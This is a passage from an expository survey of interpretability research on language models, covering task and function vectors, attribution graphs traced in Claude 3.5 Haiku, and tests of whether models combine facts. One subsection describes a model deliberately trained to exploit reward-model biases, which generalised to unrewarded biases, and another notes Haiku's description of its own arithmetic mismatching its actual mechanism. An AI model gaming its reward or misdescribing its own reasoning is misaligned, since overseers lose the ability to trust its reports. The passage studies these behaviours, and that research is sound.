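The expression in brackets is a single number, so every output is a multiple of $y_{tv}$. Swapping the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires outputs in two different directions, so the network can't do it with a single example, though it can with two because it adds their contributions.

In Dong and colleagues' simplified setting, a single example provably can't represent some tasks. They found that task vectors also fail on these tasks in practical language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts that already contain examples brought consistent but small improvements.

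Antonyms are a difficulty for this explanation because they also require swaps, yet function vectors can trigger them. Under the formula, one example can swap two different vectors only if one is the negative of the other. Language models may represent opposites in roughly this way. Or the function vector may trigger an antonym procedure that the model already has, in which case the limit doesn't apply. The simplified networks have no MLP blocks in which to store such a procedure, so the theory applies most directly to tasks that a model has to learn from the prompt alone.

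Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) studied a less artificial example, negation, in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. The two tasks were to find the negating word in sentences such as "I do not call customer service often" and to identify the part of the sentence it affects, which linguists call its scope. They tested both function vectors and task vectors in GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B, using only sentences that the model handled correctly with ten examples.

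The vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B at finding the negating word. Their accuracy at finding the scope of the negation was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, layer and answer format. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope, perhaps because replacing a state can overwrite earlier results that adding a vector leaves in place.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the difference may arise because extracting several words is a hard task to recognise, or because the models don't grasp scope well from examples. Answer length can't be the whole reason, because the vectors had only a slight effect in GPT-J even when the model had to give just the last word of the scope. A third possibility is that finding the scope requires several steps that depend on the sentence's structure, and a single vector at the end of the prompt can't set them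 all up.

### From the name to the procedure

A function vector is like the name of a procedure in a computer program. The name "sort" has four letters whether the procedure's code has ten lines or ten thousand. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector in the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, but the procedure it triggers can use any of the model's 8 billion weights. We therefore can't infer from the vector's small size whether the procedure consists of general parts or is specific to the task. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model uses its task vectors to calculate an answer.

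Of the four conditions for explaining a task by known parts, this evidence best supports the condition that each part has the same role in every task. In GPT-J, much the same small group of attention heads carries information about which task to perform across many tasks. Todd and colleagues chose these heads by their average effect on a range of tasks, so the group was not listed beforehand. To fix this, they could choose the heads using half of the tasks and then use those heads to build function vectors for the other half.

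The vector arithmetic partly predicts how the parts combine, since it produces a vector for a new task before the model is given any examples of that task. But it doesn't predict which components will respond to that vector. The accuracy figures also don't show that little of the behaviour is left unexplained, because the rest of the model stays intact and could be responsible for most of it, using structure that serves only one task.

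The list tasks would be a good way to test the remaining conditions. A researcher could cross two selections (first and last) with several operations (copying, capitals, plurals and past tenses), and use a catalogue to predict which components should carry out each step. They could then add each function vector to a prompt without examples and use path patching to trace which components respond. If selection and transformation are separate mechanisms, the components that select the last item should matter for every "last" task and for none of the "first" tasks, and those that retrieve capitals should matter for both capital tasks. Finally, the researcher could ablate all the components that weren't predicted to take part and check whether the vector still triggers the task.

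Such a prediction might fail at the step that transforms the selected item. An earlier study by Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks share many heads and MLP blocks but few neurons. The components that select an item could therefore be general, while those that turn a country into its capital or a verb into its past tense could rely on neurons that few other tasks use.

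## Attribution graphs: general and task-specific features in a production model

A function vector can make a model perform a task, but it doesn't show which components then carry it out. Attribution graphs address this question for one prompt at a time. Each graph shows the features active on the prompt and estimates of their direct effects on each other and on the output. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the current form of the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company had released five months earlier.

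Most of the circuits discussed so far consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Attribution graphs do not explain why attention heads attend where they do, but they break the MLP blocks into features. The MLP blocks are where Li and Subramani found that tasks share whole blocks but few of the neurons inside them.

### Replacing MLP blocks with features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build their graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, using features in place of neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one:

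$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training penalises both wrong predictions and feature activity, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

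Letting a feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide something the model does. For example, it doesn't show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforcing each other, as they do in the longer graph.

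The transcoder is only an approximation. For Haiku, its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the group replaced every MLP output with the predicted one, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the model got wrong or answered with high confidence.)

### From features to a graph

To study a particular prompt, the group corrects the approximation so that it reproduces the original model's output exactly. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Everything between two features is then linear, so the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

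$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \left(d_s^{\,k}\right)^{\top} J_k\, e_t$$

The source's activation is $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight. To calculate that weight, the method takes the vector $d_s^{\,k}$ that the source adds at each layer $k$, follows it through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads (the matrix $J_k$), and compares it with the vector $e_t$ that the target uses to read the stream. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. If other features contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the total is 3, and "say Austin" is active if its threshold is below 3.

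Part of the virtual weight is the same on every prompt, namely the part that runs straight along the residual stream. The rest depends on where the attention heads attend. In principle, researchers could therefore predict some of the wiring from the transcoder's weights before running a prompt. In practice, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that never occur together and so have no effect. They reduced this problem by rescaling the fixed part $V_{st}$ according to how the two activations vary together in ordinary text:

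$$V_{st}^{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

After rescaling, the strongest connections made much more sense. But the rescaled weights depend heavily on which features tend to be active together, so they are partly a summary of what the model has already done, not a prediction from the parts alone.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the group keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. To calculate influence, they ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

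$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose half of an output's input comes directly from a word in the prompt and half from a feature. If 60% of that feature's input comes from the same word and 40% from an error node, the word's total influence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The other 0.2 comes from the error node and can't be traced further, because error nodes have no inputs. In one example from the 18-layer model, the share traceable to the prompt was 0.61. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Other researchers choose their own cut-offs. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%.

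A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, they can merge three features that respond to different forms of "digital" if all that matters for the prompt is that the word starts with D. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts the method to models that also process images, likewise relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

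The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original. They usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation, then check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before measuring the effects. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and the researchers typically report the layer with the largest effect. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

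### Adding 36 and 59

The group could study addition more completely than any other case. They gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The graph for "36+59" has two main paths and a third whose precision is between theirs.

| Path | Reads the numbers | Combines them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | "add something near 57" | "near 36 plus near 60" | "the sum is near 92" |
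| Last digit | "the second number ends in 9" | "_6 + _9" | "the sum ends in 5" |

Together these favour 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

The features in the "combines them" column are necessary because of how a feature works. Its input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, $f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y)$, and therefore

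$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold. At least one term on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. An intermediate feature must recognise particular combinations, as "_6 + _9" does. Someone who knew only how features work could have predicted this extra step before seeing the graph.

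The connections also follow a rule that a person can state. Features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from features such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern in the weights that do not depend on the prompt, after limiting them to features active on at least ten of the addition prompts. This comes close to predicting the connections from the parts, though the researchers had to know the task to choose which features to include.

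When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for that prompt contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before. A catalogue of parts based on school arithmetic, or on Haiku's explanation, would have included a carrying step that the graph doesn't contain.

### Addition in a list of citations

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the "_6 + _9" feature in text with no written sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where Haiku had to predict the end of an observation period. The period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so a likely end was minute 45 (6 + 39). In an academic reference list, the feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*.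 The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36).

The citation graph contains five features that the researchers recognised from the arithmetic graphs. Two further groups represent the journal's founding date, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for those founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the features have the same function here as in a sum.

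This is some of the best evidence for a reusable part in a production model. The feature has a precise description, the researchers found it on one task and tested it on a very different one, and the intervention changed the right digit. The example also shows a general operation taking its inputs from subject-specific features. As with the copying heads that served both names and colours, the shared part is better understood than whatever directs it. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition or how it determines which numbers to add, and they leave both questions to future work.

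The feature is also a very small part. Last digits form 55 pairs if order doesn't matter, and a catalogue of parts would need an entry for each pair or one for the whole family. "Adds numbers" would be too broad a description of any one of these features, because each covers only a piece of the addition table.

Addition features can also supply an intermediate result. On "(4 + 5) * 3", Haiku correctly gives 27. Its "4 + 5" features still push towards saying 9, but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. Features that represent the type of expression help determine which effect is stronger. The "4 + 5" features compute the same sum in different contexts, but how that sum affects the output varies, so knowing what they compute is not enough to predict what the model will say.

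### Opposites in three languages

Haiku also gives the opposite of "small" when prompted in English, French or Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found similar circuits for all three prompts, with one set of features for opposites, another for smallness and a third for the language of the answer.

Of the 27 features in the groups considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active without having much effect on the answer, so the lower figure is closer to a measure of shared use. But a feature can also drop out of a graph because its influence is just below the cut-off, in which case ten understates how much the circuits share.

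The interventions are stronger evidence than either count. The researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and Haiku then gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning. The operation, the word and the language are therefore separable, much as Christensen and colleagues found for a program's function and its programming language. Lindsey and colleagues note that the features for opposites and synonyms can be seen as function vectors.

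One reservation is that the synonym features were raised to about six times their activity on their own prompt, and the output changed only at about four times, so the model was in a state that ordinary text wouldn't produce. Another is that the features for opposites seem to act on the "large" features mainly by changing where attention heads attend. The graph holds attention fixed, so it can't show this step, which turns "small" into "large".

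To see whether such sharing is common, the group compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle ones. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller research model, especially for pairs of languages with different alphabets. But the multilingual "say large" features had stronger direct connections to English words, and answers in other languages relied more on language-specific features.

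### General and specific paths to one answer

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph contains a two-step path in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contains direct connections from the "Dallas" features to "Austin", which would be expected if the model had simply learned to associate the two cities.

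Both paths favour the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model combined two facts. To separate the paths, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The step through the state therefore affects the answer, and a strong enough change to it can outweigh the direct association. Some swaps needed larger changes when the inserted features were for places that aren't US states, so features for different places with capitals may not be fully interchangeable.

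Some features in this graph are more complex than their labels. One of the "Texas" features is active mainly in text about the state's law and government. This focus hardly matters for finding the capital but could be important on another prompt. The feature has one meaning, but different parts of that meaning matter in different tasks, so it is harder to judge whether the feature has the same role in each.

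The model uses a similar pair of paths to answer which sport Michael Jordan plays. The words "plays" and "sport" activate general "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. Features for Jordan activate basketball features, which promote "basketball" and lower the score of "football". In the 18-layer model, suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer but affected the other path much less.

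The link from Jordan to basketball is specific to a fact rather than to a task. It would be useful in answering a question, writing a biography or completing a list of athletes. If we counted every such link as task-specific structure, no catalogue could be complete, because a language model stores an enormous number of facts. It seems fairer to count the link as an input to a general operation for recalling facts, provided that the operation works the same way for other people and facts.

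Part of this circuit does seem to work across different questions. In a conversation, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found these "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt. When they activated the features for Michael Batkin, a name Haiku doesn't recognise, it named a seemingly random sport. They did the same on a request for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and Haiku invented an answer instead of saying it couldn't name one.

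The same features help explain an error that Haiku makes without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. As with the addition feature, the researchers took a part found on one task and used it to explain behaviour on another. But the interventions had to be strong, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that their account of this circuit is partial.

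### A general bias and a route to chocolate

Another model gives a partial idea of how task-specific structure might arise. Marks and colleagues trained it to get high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. They then rewarded it for acting on some of these biases, and it began to act on others from the documents that it had never been rewarded for following.

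Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary documents, was active almost only in text about the invented biases. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the conversation format. They identified several more similar features and suppressed the whole group while the model was answering.

| Behaviour | Directly rewarded? | Normally | With the bias features suppressed |
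|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best ingredient for a soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The same general features therefore contribute to several unrelated behaviours, and features for poetry, law or food determine which one appears. In the soup question, however, the bias features only weakly promote "chocolate". Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, promote the word directly and more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training both strengthened the general circuit and created a "hardwired" route for chocolate.

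If they are right, rewarding a model often enough for one behaviour in one setting can give that behaviour its own path, even when a general mechanism could already produce it. Comparing graphs from before and after the training would test this more directly. Direct reward doesn't always have this result. The training had also rewarded the voting advice, yet the advice disappeared when the researchers suppressed the general features, possibly because the reward applied to political discussions, so a separate path for voting might not be active after a question about law schools.

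### How often the same features return

These cases come from one or a few prompts each. Finding out how general the features are requires looking for them across many graphs, and the result depends partly on how finely the transcoder divides the model's activity. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Because two features can serve the same function in different contexts, Lindsey and colleagues regard the sharing they measure as a lower bound.

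Some features do recur across many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features were also strongly connected to one another through weights that don't depend on the prompt. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed into more general "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal. In another test, the researchers activated features for the planned rhyme words "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. The next line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

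Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a different target, the score of a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in a model's activations. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the graphs for the same concept differed at the periphery but shared a core set of features. These features recur within one kind of problem, which shows that the concept has a stable mechanism but not that the model uses it for other tasks.

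Palit and colleagues also compared the probe's graph with the graph for the next word on the same prompts. On toxic text, ablating features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Ablating features found only in the next word's graph changed that word every time but left the average score at 101.8. The two sets of features were less separate for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's own features changed the next word in 25% of cases. Graphs for two tasks could therefore share few features either because the tasks use different mechanisms or because each graph leaves out features that don't affect its output. A researcher who compares only next-word graphs could miss a concept that the model represents in both tasks but doesn't express in either answer.

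The manual grouping of features is another obstacle to comparing many graphs. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replace it with fixed rules. They run each feature on a handful of related prompts and assign it one of four roles according to where it is active:

- detecting a particular word, such as "Texas"
- detecting a family of related words
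- representing a relation or context, with activity spread across the prompt
- preparing to say a particular word, such as "Austin".

Features with the same role and subject then form a group. In the Gemma-2-2B graph for the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. A person had earlier put 21 features into five groups. To compare the two groupings, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about each of the other 49 states, suppressed that state's groups, and activated the Texas groups. The model switched to "Austin" in 40 cases with the automatic Texas groups and in 38 with the hand-made ones. Random features never had this effect.

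They used the same rules on four kinds of two-step question, each time trying to change the answer to the one for another example.

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with grouped features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
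| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures use the best combination of groups for each pair, with the strength adjusted to the pair. The random features went through a similar search, so the difference between the columns is still informative. Birardi and Paulo also let attention change during these tests, which makes them more demanding than the tests with frozen attention.

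The four roles carry over to several kinds of question and could begin a short catalogue of kinds of feature, though every city, author and founder needs features of its own. Knowing the roles would help a researcher sort the features in a new graph, but the researcher would still have to find out which features it contains and how they connect. Much of the computation also passes outside the groups. On the Dallas prompt, the automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from the words to the answer, and the hand-made groups carried 30%.

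### The greater-than task, traced again

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". An earlier study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this ability to MLP neurons that favour years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and chose the most influential ones for the 1711 prompt. The company then tested these features with other starting years and looked at where they were active in ordinary text.

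| Numbers the feature promotes | Starting years that matter | Active in ordinary text before |
|---|---|---|
| large ones, especially above 60 | almost any | later years, including one in Roman numerals |
| above about 15 | almost any | the largest number in a series, including prices and percentages |
| about 10 to 30 | 6 to 14 | larger numbers in that range |
| around 11 | 11 only | numbers below 30 in dates, timestamps and forum posts |
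| even ones | odd years | the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons" |

The features at the top of the table are general, but they can't compare two numbers by themselves, because they promote 62 whether the war began in 1711 or 1790. The narrow features do depend on the starting year, but some look more like entries in a lookup table than a rule for comparing numbers. Another influential feature promotes small numbers, which seems the opposite of what the task requires.

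This picture is less tidy than the earlier one, although both describe the same network doing the same task. The choice of prompt may explain part of the difference. Selecting features by their influence on a prompt that contains "11" tends to turn up features that respond to 11. Goodfire acknowledges that selecting features over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The difference could also come from the transcoder, which breaks the computation into sparse units that need not match the neurons.

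The feature in the last row would be the most interesting for a catalogue. Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, from odd and even numbers to pros and cons, and calls it a "computational primitive". The evidence is its effect on the model's scores for numbers and the text in which it is most active. For another feature, these two kinds of evidence conflicted on whether the starting year matters. Activating the opposition feature in both settings, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "_6 + _9", would better test whether it has one role.

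### What the graphs leave out

The published Haiku cases are a selection of successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. The cases therefore show that Haiku has some general parts, but we can't use them to estimate how much of its behaviour those parts explain. The failures might also differ in kind from the successes. On a request with scrambled capital letters, for instance, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out why Haiku refused.

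Frozen attention is a serious gap for a catalogue that began with attention heads. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", induction can supply "Sally". Haiku's graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted "Sally" in the output. It doesn't show the matching step that distinguishes induction from simple copying. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. When Haiku chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but not to the reason 1945 was correct.

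Ameisen and colleagues outline a way to extend the method by splitting a head's attention score into one term for every pair of features at the two positions. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of expansion to turn small transformers into programs. The number of terms makes this difficult, since 235 active features at each position give more than 55,000 pairs for a single head. Later work on this problem includes *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, which is cited in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs.

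The simplified diagrams also omit many features that Lindsey and colleagues call "boring". On an addition prompt, a large share of the active features represent only that the text concerns numbers, or make every number more likely as the next word. These features are necessary, but they don't help explain why the model outputs 95 rather than 94. Because the simplified diagrams leave out such features, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams account for. The diagrams therefore don't show whether the condition that little is left over is met.

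How much reuse we find also depends on whether we count very general features. A feature for "this is about numbers" probably recurs on almost every arithmetic prompt, so counting it would raise the overlap between any two arithmetic graphs. Leaving it out would make the graphs look more task-specific than they are. We could report the overlap twice, once for all the influential features and once for only those that affect the difference between the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

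## Behavioural tests of whether models combine what they know

Behavioural tests take less work than attribution graphs, which each cover a single prompt and require access to the model's activations. A researcher asks a model for each step of a problem separately and then asks the combined question. This is practical for thousands of questions and for models whose weights are secret. If the model composes the steps, it should usually answer the combined question correctly when it can answer each step.

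### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of how often this expectation fails in 2022. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model answers each step correctly but fails the combined question. Suppose a model receives 100 two-step questions. It gets both steps right for 60 of them, and for 36 of those 60 it also gets the combined question right. The gap is

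$$\frac{60 - 36}{60} = 40\%$$

The other 40 questions don't count, because the model failed at least one of their steps. The gap is also the error rate of a simple prediction from parts, that the model will answer a question correctly if it can do both steps. This prediction is wrong for 24 of the 60 questions.

Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions that required two facts about celebrities and encyclopaedic topics. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, extended the test to newer models and 18 tasks. Each task applies one function and then another:

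| Task | Input | After the first step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then Spanish | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Film's director, then birth year | Cape Fear | Martin Scorsese | 1942 |
| Add 100, then double | 922 | 1022 | 2044 |

Some tasks have a second route, such as doubling 922 first and then adding 200. For these tasks, a question counted towards the gap only if the model could do the steps of both routes.

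Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta, failed between 20% and 100% of the combined questions whose steps it could do, depending on the task. The number of questions in a task for which it could do every step did not predict how many it could combine (r² = 0.00). Khandelwal and Pavlick compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 questions each.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
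|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |

The last two rows compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model of the same generation. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed them 2,000 tokens for this. They interpret the large difference between the two OpenAI models cautiously, because the company hasn't published how it built o4-mini.

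Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size, and Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that the gap had not shrunk with size in GPT-3, because larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations. All the models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages may not describe current systems.

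### What a failed combination can mean

A model may fail because it hasn't recognised the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts gave ten solved examples but no instructions, so the model had to infer from pairs such as 922 and 2044 that it should add 100 and double the result. When they added an instruction like "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it fell more steeply with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came substantially closer to closing it. The larger models' original gap therefore probably arose partly because they failed to identify the combination.

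Unreliable steps can produce a gap too. Suppose a model randomly gets each step wrong one time in ten. It would then fail 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the two-step questions whose steps it had passed separately, even if it always connected the steps correctly, because it has to get both steps right again. Khandelwal and Pavlick removed this randomness by always taking the model's most likely next token, but a model can still recall a fact under one wording and fail to recall it under another.

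Other failures come from grading. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a composition gap in 33–48% of families of maths problems, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 reviewed these cases and attributed 22–29% of them to grading or formatting errors, such as a correct answer that the grading software couldn't read. With those cases excluded, the gap remained in 24–37% of the families.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) examines 251 wrong answers to questions for which the model could recall every fact, and classifies 70 of them as scoring or formatting errors. In nearly half of the other 181, the model had the right dates but put them in the wrong order. A question about what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing requires three dates and a comparison. If the separate questions used to check recall tested only the dates, the comparison was untested, and these failures could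 come from a missing part rather than a failure to combine known parts.

The gap therefore depends on how the researcher divides up the task, and it doesn't show whether a part is missing or the parts are badly connected. To find out which, researchers have looked for the intermediate answer inside the model.

### Following two facts through the layers

A common method is the logit lens. A model normally applies its output matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer, to convert the residual stream into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer:

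$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

If "Stevie" scores highly in a middle layer while the model reads "the singer of 'Superstition'", the model has probably retrieved Stevie Wonder, even though the prompt doesn't name him.

Yang and colleagues used the lens to test both steps of completing prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They ran the tests on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, with three sizes of LLaMA-2. For the first step, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether the score for Stevie Wonder rose. For the second, they made a tiny change to the activation in the direction that raises this score most, then checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Each test would succeed half the time by chance.

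| Parameters | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% |

These are the figures for the best layer. Evidence for the first step grew with model size, but evidence for the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why the gap had not shrunk in larger GPT-3 models.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the joint figure adds little evidence that the steps are connected. Results also varied widely by type of question. For questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, the first test succeeded on 92–100% of prompts and the second on 82–89%, depending on the model.

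*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the combination fails. Its prompts include "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. The study read activations with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a second prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the activation represents. Patchscopes sometimes revealed the intermediate answer in early layers where the logit lens did not.

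In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer first became readable around layer 8, at the word "Imagine". The final answer became readable around layer 17, at the end of the prompt. In between, information passed from the first position to the second. The group detected this partly by blocking attention between the two positions for a few layers.

Across six models, the intermediate answer was readable in 46–75% of the questions the model got right and in 41–78% of those it got wrong despite having both facts. So the first step had worked in many of the failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this pattern in earlier work as a disconnect between forming the intermediate answer and reasoning with it.

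Biran and colleagues suspect that the intermediate answer often appears too late, after the layers that hold the second fact, as it did in the small network trained on invented facts. In LLaMA 3 8B, it appeared around layer 12 in failures and layer 9 in successes, which fits this explanation. But in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes, so lateness isn't the whole explanation.

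They tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They stored an activation from a later layer, reran the prompt, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the model use the earlier layers again on what it has already computed, without any new information. Back-patching corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and position.

That range is generous, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has up to 780 such pairs, and some might produce the right answer by chance. Testing random changes to the same activations would show how often this happens. Still, the successful pairs formed a pattern. For example, at the end of the prompt, moving activations from upper layers to lower ones helped most.

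### When the network is built or trained to connect the steps

One possible remedy is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once so that a stored fact is available at both steps. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that looping alone was not enough. Trained on artificial text, both a looped and a standard transformer answered almost none of the two-step questions whose intermediate entity had not appeared in any two-step training example.

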